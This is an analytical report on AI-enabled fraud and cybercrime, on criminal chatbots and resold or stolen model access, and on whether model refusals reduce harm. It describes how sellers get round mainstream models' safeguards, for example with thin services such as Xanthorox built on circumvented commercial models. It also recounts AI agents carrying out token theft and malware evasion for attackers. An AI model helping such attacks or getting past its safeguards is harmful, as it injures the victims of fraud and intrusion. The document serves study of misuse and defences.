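In 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, included a section on AI in its annual report for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. There are no earlier figures to compare these with, so they don't show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

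Investment scams account for $632 million of the total, according to Shadow AI Watch. The FBI, as quoted there, classifies complaints as AI-related based on what victims write and the keywords they use, and says the true number could be higher. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) goes further and calls the figure a minimum.

The first half of that is easy to believe, since victims don't notice a good voice clone. But the method could also overcount. A keyword search might pick up a victim who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by humans, or one who wrongly assumed that a convincing caller was a machine. The undercount is probably larger, but these figures don't show by how much. They also don't separate voice clones and live face swaps from fake profiles or forged documents, or show whether the fraudster bought a tool or used a free one.

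UK Finance sorts losses by type of scam rather than by technology, but it reports that losses in Britain are falling in scams where a caller pretends to be someone the victim trusts. Those losses should be rising if cloned voices were driving fraud everywhere. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. Losses to "CEO fraud", in which someone poses as an executive to get an employee to make a payment, were £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021.

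In the United States, by contrast, losses to people impersonating government officials almost doubled in a year, from $406 million to $798 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Fraudsters targeting either country can buy the same software, so something else must explain much of the difference. Better checks by British banks are one likely reason. The two countries' categories and reporting systems also differ, so the comparison is rough.

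British losses to investment and romance scams reached record highs, at £221.5 million and £39.2 million. Live face-swapping would be most useful in these long deceptions, so the figures are consistent with AI making them more effective, but also with fraudsters moving to scams that banks find harder to stop. UK Finance says victims can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the frauds it recorded in 2025 began earlier.

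### Do AI tools make scams more profitable?

Chainalysis compared scams whose accounts had sent money to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, with scams that had no visible link to such sellers. The linked scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, and received about nine times as many payments a day.

Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* similarly describes "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different gangs, not the same gang with and without AI, and a large gang is more likely to buy software than a small one.

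Suppose, for example, that AI tools are useless, that large gangs earn $5 million each and that small gangs earn $500,000. If 60% of the gangs that buy AI tools are large, the buyers earn $3.2 million on average. If only 5% of the other gangs are large, those gangs average $725,000. These are almost exactly the averages that Chainalysis reported, even though the tools in the example have no effect.

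Other results in the same testimony make this explanation more plausible. Scams that use social media accounts bought in bulk earn 238 times as much as regular scams, and those that use phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing people's details) earn 688 times as much. Both ratios are far larger than the 4.5-fold gap for AI. Bulk accounts surely help, but they are very unlikely to multiply a gang's income by 238. A more natural explanation is that big, professional gangs buy more of everything.

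The way Chainalysis finds the links could also exaggerate the gap. When it has identified more of a gang's accounts, it is more likely to spot a payment to an AI seller and can also attribute more income to that gang. But Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Chainalysis would put those gangs in the comparison group, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

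The figures provide little evidence that AI makes each victim pay more. Dividing the median daily income by the average number of daily payments gives about $138 per payment for scams linked to AI sellers and $133 for the rest. This calculation is crude because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that the difference in income comes mainly from the number of payments. Scams linked to AI sellers may receive more payments because AI helps a scammer talk to more people at once, or because they are run by large gangs with more staff.

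Chainalysis could separate these explanations by following gangs of similar size and comparing how income changes for those that buy a tool and those that don't. Until someone does this, the finding is good evidence that successful scammers buy AI tools, but only weak evidence that the tools caused their success.

### How close fraud services come to being a commodity

Lawful voice cloning meets all four criteria for commoditised misuse. The products are similar, the companies publish their prices, a user needs only a recording and an email address, and switching companies is easy. However, the user gets only a voice, which is not in itself a fraud.

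Face-swapping software does less well. The core program is standard, but each custom face is a separate order negotiated with the seller by private message. Buyers don't need to know how to install the software, but they need an expensive computer and preferably a stand-in whose face resembles the target's. They can switch products, since 404 Media found at least three rivals, one at a similar price, but a customer who has paid for a year in advance and bought several custom faces would lose that money.

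Scammers who order through a guarantee marketplace have somewhere to complain, unlike Peter, who might pay a nudification website and receive nothing. Too little is known about the prices and reliability of services for passing identity checks to judge them in the same way.

Fraudsters lack skill more than anything else. Haotian AI can supply the swapped face, but someone still has to spend weeks persuading a stranger to hand over her savings. The gangs in Southeast Asia have largely met that need with forced labour, and Robinson cites an estimate of 300,000 trafficked people working in their compounds.

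## Criminal chatbots and resold accounts

Criminal chatbots are language-model services advertised for crime, which a fraudster can use to write malicious programs or convincing emails. Their names often end in "GPT", and sellers advertise them as never refusing. Sellers use such names for quite different products, and a mainstream model's refusals affect only some of them.

### What the customer actually gets

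Some sellers charge for access to a modified open-weight model that no longer refuses. No mainstream developer ever sees the requests.

Other sellers simply pass each request to a mainstream model and return the answer. They have to find a way around the model's safeguards and keep it working. If the model's developer fixes the weakness, all of a seller's customers start getting refusals on the same day.

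Buyers can also get access to a resold, shared or stolen mainstream account. Sometimes they get only an API key, a code that lets a program use a hosted model at the account holder's expense. The model is the ordinary one and refuses the same requests it would refuse from anyone else, but buyers avoid the full price, a regional restriction, an identity check or a ban.

| Product | Do the mainstream model's refusals apply? | What else its developer can do |
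|---|---|---|
| Modified open-weight model | No | Nothing |
| Thin service | Yes, unless the seller has found a way around them | Close the seller's account or retire the model |
| Resold or stolen account | Yes | Close the account or cancel the key, once it notices |

Buyers can't tell from the advertisement which of these they are paying for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a toolkit called Xanthorox is advertised as "bespoke" and "self-hosted". Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the seller had circumvented. One of them was Google's own Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The seller has good reason to hide this, because customers might try Gemini directly or worry that Google could see their requests.

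### The first wave

Most of the early criminal chatbots were thin services too. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums, along with Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people publish chatbots built on other companies' models. They found 14 commercial services and 198 publicly available projects. The commercial trade was small, with 25 relevant listings among the 13,353 they collected.

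The researchers found eight models behind the products whose workings they could establish, and only two were open-weight. The projects almost had to use mainstream models, because the two websites mainly offered those. The commercial services are a fairer test of which models sellers choose. Lin and colleagues identified or inferred the model behind seven of these services, and six used models hosted by OpenAI.

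Some of these sellers had circumvented safeguards. Others used old OpenAI models that had few safeguards, and three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month, and the expensive services were not reliably better. BadGPT cost $120 a month, but only 22% of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled into a runnable program. For Evil-GPT, which cost $10, the figure was 57%. Even code that compiled often did not do what the customer wanted. The researchers asked nine services for programs to attack two publicly known vulnerabilities. They received 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

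The chatbots' phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, were not very convincing either. Participants in an online test recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before the chatbot era. The test left out the senders' addresses, which people normally use to spot a fake.

The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, almost three times the average for a sample of well-known ordinary chatbots on the same site. This probably exaggerates the demand for crime. The researchers found candidates partly by filtering for sexual and otherwise unsuitable content, so many users may have wanted erotic role-play from a chatbot that could also write malware. In March 2024, months after the researchers had reported the projects, 150 of the 198 were still available on the platforms.

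### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, the most famous of the commercial services, appeared in the summer of 2023 at €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments made to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September. Of that, $26,783 came from 27 Bitcoin payments, so unless WormGPT had other addresses, it had a few dozen serious customers at most.

Some buyers may have received nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them, though seven of their other purchases succeeded. The revenue shows only what people would pay for a chatbot with a notorious name, and is weak evidence of how much crime they committed with it.

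Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says WormGPT was reportedly a version of GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. WormGPT's creator closed it within months and blamed the publicity, but other sellers took over the name. One version, which Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4, went on sale in September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. Its sellers won't say which model they use. A rival chatbot is free, and its creator claims more than 500 registered users.

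Unit 42's own figures suggest that the market for such tools is small. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, who presumably included journalists, researchers and people who never bought anything. Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against these tools, still warns that they give "virtually anyone" abilities that only experts once had.

### Three years of forum discussions

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* provides much better evidence of what criminals do with AI. Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre searched its CrimeBB archive, which holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept only discussions that began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

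The researchers chose threads in three ways. They picked 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 spread across the subjects into which a computer model had sorted the discussions. They also used a language model, running on their own machines, to look for threads about using AI to code or hack, which added 2,603. Two people read these 3,202 threads (the paper also gives the total as 3,203), and one of them went on to read more than 20,000 other discussions.

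The language model made many mistakes, and about a fifth of the threads it picked were irrelevant. It also strongly favoured long conversations about AI-assisted coding, so most of the sample is not typical of the forums. But this bias makes the main result more convincing, because successful criminal programmers would be most likely to turn up in those conversations.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that forum members were fascinated by criminal chatbots but rarely seemed to get anything out of them. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chatbot conversations about crime in very general terms. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from a criminal chatbot or used one to make working tools. Interest declined from early 2024. People who said they had developed one widely reported chatbot complained about the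 media attention and admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT.

Most members who did find AI useful asked mainstream chatbots for help with ordinary programming, often for a legal job or a hobby. One was delighted with a script that emailed him the subject lines in his inbox. No mainstream model would refuse to write that, nor would it refuse much of the work behind a cybercrime business. A developer can train its model to refuse to write ransomware, but it can hardly train it to refuse to build a website or fix a server.

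Experienced programmers saved time, while beginners struggled because they couldn't spot the mistakes in the chatbot's output. For tasks specific to cybercrime, most people still used ready-made scripts. AI made more difference to low-paying schemes that were already heavily automated, such as filling spam websites with articles and running fake social media accounts. Some romance scammers used it to talk to more victims, though others complained that lonely men were now talking to chatbots instead.

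The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which raised the total from about 98,000 threads over three years to 175,290. Changes in the archive could account for some of the increase, but AI has probably become a far more common subject. The researchers read 575 threads for this update and found that forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help but complained that they couldn't make money from it.

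### The trade in mainstream accounts

Because forum members mostly want mainstream models, they also trade in access to them. Hughes and his colleagues describe a lively market in resold chatbot accounts, and requests for help evading bans. Many buyers had simply reached their usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account. Sophos, another security company, found sellers offering API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Two of the sellers were new to underground marketplaces, but their posts quickly attracted interest.

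Fraud is also common in this market. In 2026 the Cambridge researchers noticed a clear increase in obvious scams, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

A buyer whose account works may still not get the model he paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer them. They found 17 of these services through academic papers rather than crime forums. Researchers had used them in 187 papers.

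The team tested eight models at each of three resellers by sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The GPT-5 sold by two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. On questions from a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the team bought it from Google and about 37% through the resellers. In tests on models whose identity the team knew, the matching method wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time, which would average less than one false alarm in 24 cases.

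If shops that serve academics sell one model as another, those that serve criminals are unlikely to be more honest. A buyer who pays for GPT-5 but gets a small open-weight model unknowingly faces that model's refusals instead of OpenAI's safeguards, but he also loses most of the ability he paid for.

Requests made with a stolen API key appear to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took AI keys from companies they had broken into, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An identity check at sign-up would not have helped, because the account's owner was genuine. Microsoft has gone to court over stolen access to its AI services.

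### Do refusals keep AI-enabled crime small?

Hughes, Collier and Thomas conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hinder large-scale criminal use of AI. Their main evidence is forum members' frustration. Since late 2024, members have found it increasingly hard to get around the safeguards of mainstream models, and the methods they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models but found them slower and much less useful.

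This kind of friction should hurt sellers more than hobbyists. A hobbyist who wants one malicious program needs a method that works once, while someone selling a thin service by the month needs one that works every day and has angry customers whenever it fails. The researchers also cite a forum member who sold fake nudes for $1 each in 2023. People probably wouldn't have paid him if any chatbot had made the images on request. The researchers suggest using such prices to measure how well safeguards work.

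*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraudsters on the dark web forum Dread, also found little use of AI in the later stages of a crime. It counted eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events that involved carrying out a fraud and extracting the money. Most discussion of AI was about the tools and abilities that fraudsters acquire beforehand. This supports the finding that forum members make limited use of AI, but not the claim that refusals are the reason.

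It is harder to establish that refusals were what held beginners back, because beginners also got little out of chatbots built on altered open-weight models, which don't refuse. If refusals had been the main obstacle, these chatbots should have been a great success. More likely, beginners lacked both a capable model and the skill to use one. Refusals can keep a capable model from helping beginners, but the forums can't show what they would do with a capable model that refused nothing.

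Successful users may also keep quiet. The Cambridge researchers reply that if somebody had found a method that worked, others would have started selling tools and guides based on it, and they saw no such market. This argument is reasonable, but their own data suggests that forum discussion can decline after either success or failure. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, and the researchers think this may be because the technique worked and people no longer needed to ask about it. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, which they take as a sign of failure. They have good grounds for treating the two differently, since forum members complained that the chatbots were useless.

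Professional criminals are largely missing from the data, because anyone can join these forums and serious gangs do their business elsewhere. When forum members discussed deepfake video in commercial fraud, for example, they were mostly speculating from news reports. Meanwhile, Haotian AI was selling face-swapping software on Telegram to what seem to be large scam operations.

The conclusion may also soon be out of date. Models have improved a great deal even since July 2026. So far, beginners have failed largely because they can't find and fix a chatbot's mistakes, and they need less skill to use a model that makes fewer of them. As this barrier weakens, more will depend on whether the model refuses.

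### What the AI companies have caught

AI companies have records of what people asked their models to do, which the forums don't show. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and only 54 were used to move deeper into a network that the user had already broken into.

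The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The company also found that the least skilled users tried about 16 different attack techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. This appears to conflict with the Cambridge finding that AI does little for beginners, though an attacker can try 16 techniques without succeeding at any. Anthropic chose these accounts because it knew enough about them to analyse them, and it designed the risk scores itself, so better detection could explain part of the rise in risk ratings.

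Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more serious attacks. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to accounts without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used AI to check whether security software was detecting its malware and to rebuild it if so. The group also attacked hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method that Microsoft had described in July. From such cases, Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. CyberScoop described this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

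Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports the first time the company caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this. The Cambridge researchers had seen no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, so this is the sort of case that public forums would miss.

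The Cambridge researchers may still be right about ordinary forum members despite these incidents. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, and both companies have an interest in showing that their models are powerful and their investigators vigilant. But obstacles that stop thousands of beginners don't help much against capable attackers, and a few of those can do enormous damage. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins exposed the data of roughly 200 organisations that were customers of a single software company.

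Refusals did not stop them either. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report, but Claude had already done a good deal of the work by then. One encouraging sign for safeguards is that none of the misuse involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have had fewer chances to use these models, or those who did use them may not have been caught yet.

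## The substitution argument: would a refused user go elsewhere?

Peter can buy a fake nude for 31 cents and a scammer can rent somebody else's face, so it is reasonable to ask why an AI company should bother refusing either of them. The argument that refusals are futile has three premises:

1. The same capability is available elsewhere.
2. Refused users will find it and switch to it.
3. The substitute does as much harm as the original would have done.

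If all three are true, refusals prevent very little. Substitution means that a refused user switches to another tool or seller, and the argument works only if nearly all refused users do.

### The argument at its strongest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of the substitution argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the request to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Many abusers therefore don't need to go elsewhere, because nothing in their requests looks abusive.

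Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to sit where attacks arrive, as email scanners do, since a scanner works equally well whether a human, a mainstream model or an open-weight model wrote the message. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that refusals can do harm. If companies make their models useless for finding software bugs, defenders lose a good tool, while motivated attackers can train their own. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gap between the best models and what is publicly available at a few months at most. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, the priority should be resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it.

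Others hold parts of the same view. The policy paper *AI security policy* calls guardrails on hosted models modestly effective but says sophisticated users can turn to open models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects to relying on restricted access for longer than a couple of years, though she is open to some restrictions as part of a broader strategy. People who are much more frightened of AI often agree about open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models will probably undermine most of the defences AI companies propose, and treats this as a reason for alarm.

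The strongest version of the argument is therefore that refusals have some effect, but mainly stop people who would have done little harm. On this view, they also get in the way of legitimate users and draw attention away from better defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that refusals create friction for casual abusers. They also want models to refuse to make child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Synthetic intimate imagery (AI-made sexual images of a real person without that person's consent) is harder, because a model can't tell whether the woman in a photograph has agreed, so it can refuse to make these images only by refusing all nudes. They think this is worthwhile, presumably because far fewer people need nudes from a chatbot than need emails. The phisher is therefore a much better example than Peter for anyone who wants to show that refusals are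 futile. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor's own treatment of nudes seems to confirm.

### Compared with what?

A refusal's counterfactual effect is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined the related question of how much harm a developer adds by releasing a model's weights. They call this the marginal risk, meaning the additional risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

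Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that existed before open models. Next she looks for evidence that open models add to that risk and asks how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, she states her assumptions and what she doesn't know.

The answer depends heavily on the threat. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The attacks that Google and Anthropic have reported since then are a good reason to reassess that risk. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable for synthetic intimate imagery. Skilled people had long made fake nudes in Photoshop, but with an open model, one person could fine-tune a version that depicts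 a specific woman and pass it to beginners.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. Two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists. They say that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates something cheap and accessible. That argument is convenient for a company that publishes open-weight models, but it is hard to dispute when applied to a single release.

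*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that the safety policies of six AI companies referred in some form to the substitution argument when discussing their own safeguards. These policies deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but the logic is the same as for fake nudes. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It could do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remained stricter than the competitor's.

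Williams and colleagues doubt that abusers always know which model is most permissive or can always switch to it easily, particularly from a hosted model to an open one. They also think a second permissive model would probably help abusers, who can combine the strengths of both.

A bigger problem is that every company can make the same calculation. If five equally good image models all produce fake nudes, each developer can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent almost nothing, because users would move to the other four. If all five refused, users would have to look much harder. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to give him cancer. Each owner can claim that protecting him would have made no difference.

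The baseline for comparison also changes over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers always compare a new model with the riskiest one already available, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For instance, if ten successive releases were each 5% riskier than the last, the tenth would be 63% riskier than the model that preceded the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, so such an increase could easily go unnoticed.

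*Marginal risk is BS* rejects the whole approach on moral grounds. It gives the example of a badly run laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would hardly excuse it. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm a refusal prevents.

Nobody can recall the open-weight models people have already downloaded, even if every developer starts refusing tomorrow. For still images, this is a strong argument that refusals are futile, because old models are good enough. The argument is weaker where abusers want the newest capabilities. If open models always trail the newest models by six months, defenders can use that time to fix whatever the newest models can break before people who depend on open models catch up.

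### Putting a number on it

Let *a* be the share of refused users who give up, and let *q* be the harm the substitute does relative to the original, so that *q* = 1 means it is just as harmful. The remaining users, 1 − *a*, switch, and each does *q* times the harm he would otherwise have done. The share of harm averted is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)*q*

In an invented example, 40% of casual users give up when a model refuses, and the rest find a substitute that does 80% as much harm. The refusals avert 52% of the harm (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), even though most of the users switch. If only 5% of determined buyers give up and their substitute is 95% as harmful, refusals avert about 10% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

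The overall effect of refusals depends on the size of each group and how much harm its members would do. Suppose a chatbot refuses 900 casual users and 100 determined ones. If every user would have done equal harm, the refusals avert 48% of it. If each determined user would have done 20 times as much harm as a casual one, the refusals avert only 23%.

The value of *q* varies widely between crimes. It is probably close to one for a fake nude of a classmate, where quality hardly matters. It should be lower for hacking, at least for the forum members in the Cambridge study who found open-weight models slower and much less useful. It can also exceed one. A man who asks a chatbot for a picture of a colleague in a bikini, gets a refusal and finds a nudification site may end up with an explicit video. If the substitute were 20% more harmful and only 5% of users gave up, refusals would increase total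 harm by 14%.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the campaign had probably gone ahead with Chinese models running locally. The user was unusually determined and the wider programme employed at least hundreds of people, so a refusal was unlikely to stop the campaign.

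The campaign then achieved almost nothing. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the posts on X typically got no response. The refusal should not get credit for this failure, because OpenAI found that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

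OpenAI did learn about the campaign, however, because the user came back for help with editing. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of monitoring a notable potential safety advantage of closed models, since investigators can judge an account with hundreds of requests much more easily than a model can judge a single request. If an abuser switches to an open-weight model, the provider loses that evidence. The formula omits this loss and the possibility that fear of a ban or prosecution deters some people from asking at all.

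### What a paid seller changes

Suppose it costs $20,000 to modify a model to produce convincing fake nudes and to build a website around it. A person who wants fake nudes of one colleague will not spend that much, but a seller with 10,000 customers can recover the money by charging each an extra $2. Someone still has to overcome the model's safeguard, but customers are unlikely to notice the added cost.

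This makes it hard for developers to price abusers out. If better safeguards doubled the seller's cost to $40,000, each of his 10,000 customers would pay only another $2. Measures that reduce the number of customers have more effect, because a seller with 500 customers would have to charge each one $40 to recover the original $20,000. Repeated costs also hurt small sellers. If a developer kept closing the weakness that a seller relied on, and this cost the seller $20,000 a month, he would have to charge each customer $2 a month if he had 10,000 customers, but $100 a month if he had 200.

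Sellers also change both numbers in the formula. Fewer casual users give up when they can pay for a substitute, and competition gives sellers a reason to make that substitute good. If the share of casual users who give up fell from 40% to 10%, and the substitute became 95% as harmful instead of 80%, a refusal would avert 14.5% of the harm instead of 52%. This effect should be strongest for automated services and weaker for Haotian AI, which needs staff for every sale.

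Refusals may be one reason nudification sites have customers at all, and they were probably one reason the forum member who charged $1 per fake nude had customers too. If a developer's refusals made 90% of would-be abusers give up, the other 10% would still go to the sellers. The tens of millions of visits to nudification sites therefore don't show that refusals have failed.

Suppose researchers could somehow establish that 600 customers of a paid site came there after a chatbot refused them. If the chatbot refused 600 people in total, all of them switched, but if it refused 6,000, 90% gave up. The site's traffic and revenue would be the same in both cases, because people who give up don't appear in anybody's figures.

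This defence of refusals is too strong if it treats a large market as evidence that refusals create demand for sellers and a small market as evidence that refusals work, because then no market could count as evidence against them. Sellers also spend some of their revenue on advertising, which may attract people who would never have asked a chatbot. A better test is to measure how total abuse changes when a popular model starts or stops complying, which is why Grok's behaviour in the winter of 2025–26 is useful evidence.

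### When the easy option disappears

Criminologists have long argued over whether blocking an opportunity prevents a crime or just displaces it. Abuse is displaced when it shifts to another place, tool or time after an intervention. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or riskier by changing the setting, for example with better locks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was smaller on average than the reduction where the measure applied.

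These percentages count observations, not crimes, so they don't mean 26% of the prevented burglaries happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement, and the figures are only a general guide. An evaluation can also miss a burglar who moves to the other side of the city. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of measures covering larger areas, didn't find displacement to be common either.

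The most striking evidence concerns suicide in Britain, where homes once used gas that contained carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for almost 2,300 suicides (40%) in 1963 and hardly any by 1975.

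Suicides by other methods must therefore have increased by only about 265. Even if all of these were people who would otherwise have used gas, nearly nine in ten of the gas suicides were not replaced by suicides using another method. This calculation is rough because other things changed in those twelve years, and some of them, such as rising unemployment, would have pushed suicides up. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that the overall suicide rate fell between 1962 and 1971 although unemployment was rising, contrary to earlier British experience. Part of the increase in other methods therefore probably had nothing to do with gas.

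The averages may hide more switching between methods in some groups. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman found that gas suicides declined among both sexes and at all ages, but suicides by other means rose markedly in some groups. Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. Overall suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands as the gas became safer, and in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew asked whether an unrelated increase had hidden the benefit.

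Even so, the English figures are strong evidence against the assumption that motivated people always find another way. It is hard to imagine a stronger motive, yet suicides by other available methods did not replace most of the deaths. Clarke and Mayhew conclude that people choose suicide when they have access to a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Similarly, many men who would type a request into a chatbot may find it too difficult or repugnant to give their card details to a website called something like "undress her".

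The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. Suppliers eventually made the gas safe in every home, whereas a refusal blocks one tool and leaves others easy to find. A suicidal crisis often passes, while a man who wants a fake nude can return to the idea next week. The gas case makes it very unlikely that no refused user gives up, but we can't tell from it whether 10% or 40% do when a substitute is so easy to find.

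Car theft is a closer parallel, because British manufacturers also protected only part of the market. They agreed to fit steering column locks, which stop a thief from steering a car he has broken into. Webb explains in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that the British agreement, unlike the German rules, applied only to new passenger cars. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* compared samples of up to 460 thefts in London from 1969 and 1973. New cars' share of the thefts fell from 20.9% to 5.1%, but the locks also seemed to redirect thieves to cars without them. The share alone can't show how many thieves gave up, since it would also fall if all of them took older cars instead.

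As steering column locks became more common, thieves had fewer cars without them to steal instead. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, an evaluation covering Germany, Britain and the United States, found that the locks reduced theft, particularly by people who wanted a car only temporarily. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity* is less favourable, concluding that the locks slowed the rise in British car theft but did not stop it. Manufacturers later added stronger devices, especially electronic immobilisers. Farrell and Brown (2015), in *Origins of Crime Drop*, report that crime fell disproportionately among adolescents, as one would expect if better security deters novices more easily than professionals.

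Mainstream image models that refuse nudification requests are like the new cars of 1971, which had steering locks while many older cars on the street did not. But a thief had to find an unlocked car himself, at some risk of arrest. Nudification services pay affiliates to find customers, so a refused user may not have to search for an alternative.

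## Open-weight models and what their developers can still withhold

Developers cannot take back open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but they can train a new model to refuse harmful requests or try to keep it from learning how to fulfil them. The second approach is much harder to undo once people can download the model.

### Refusing and being unable

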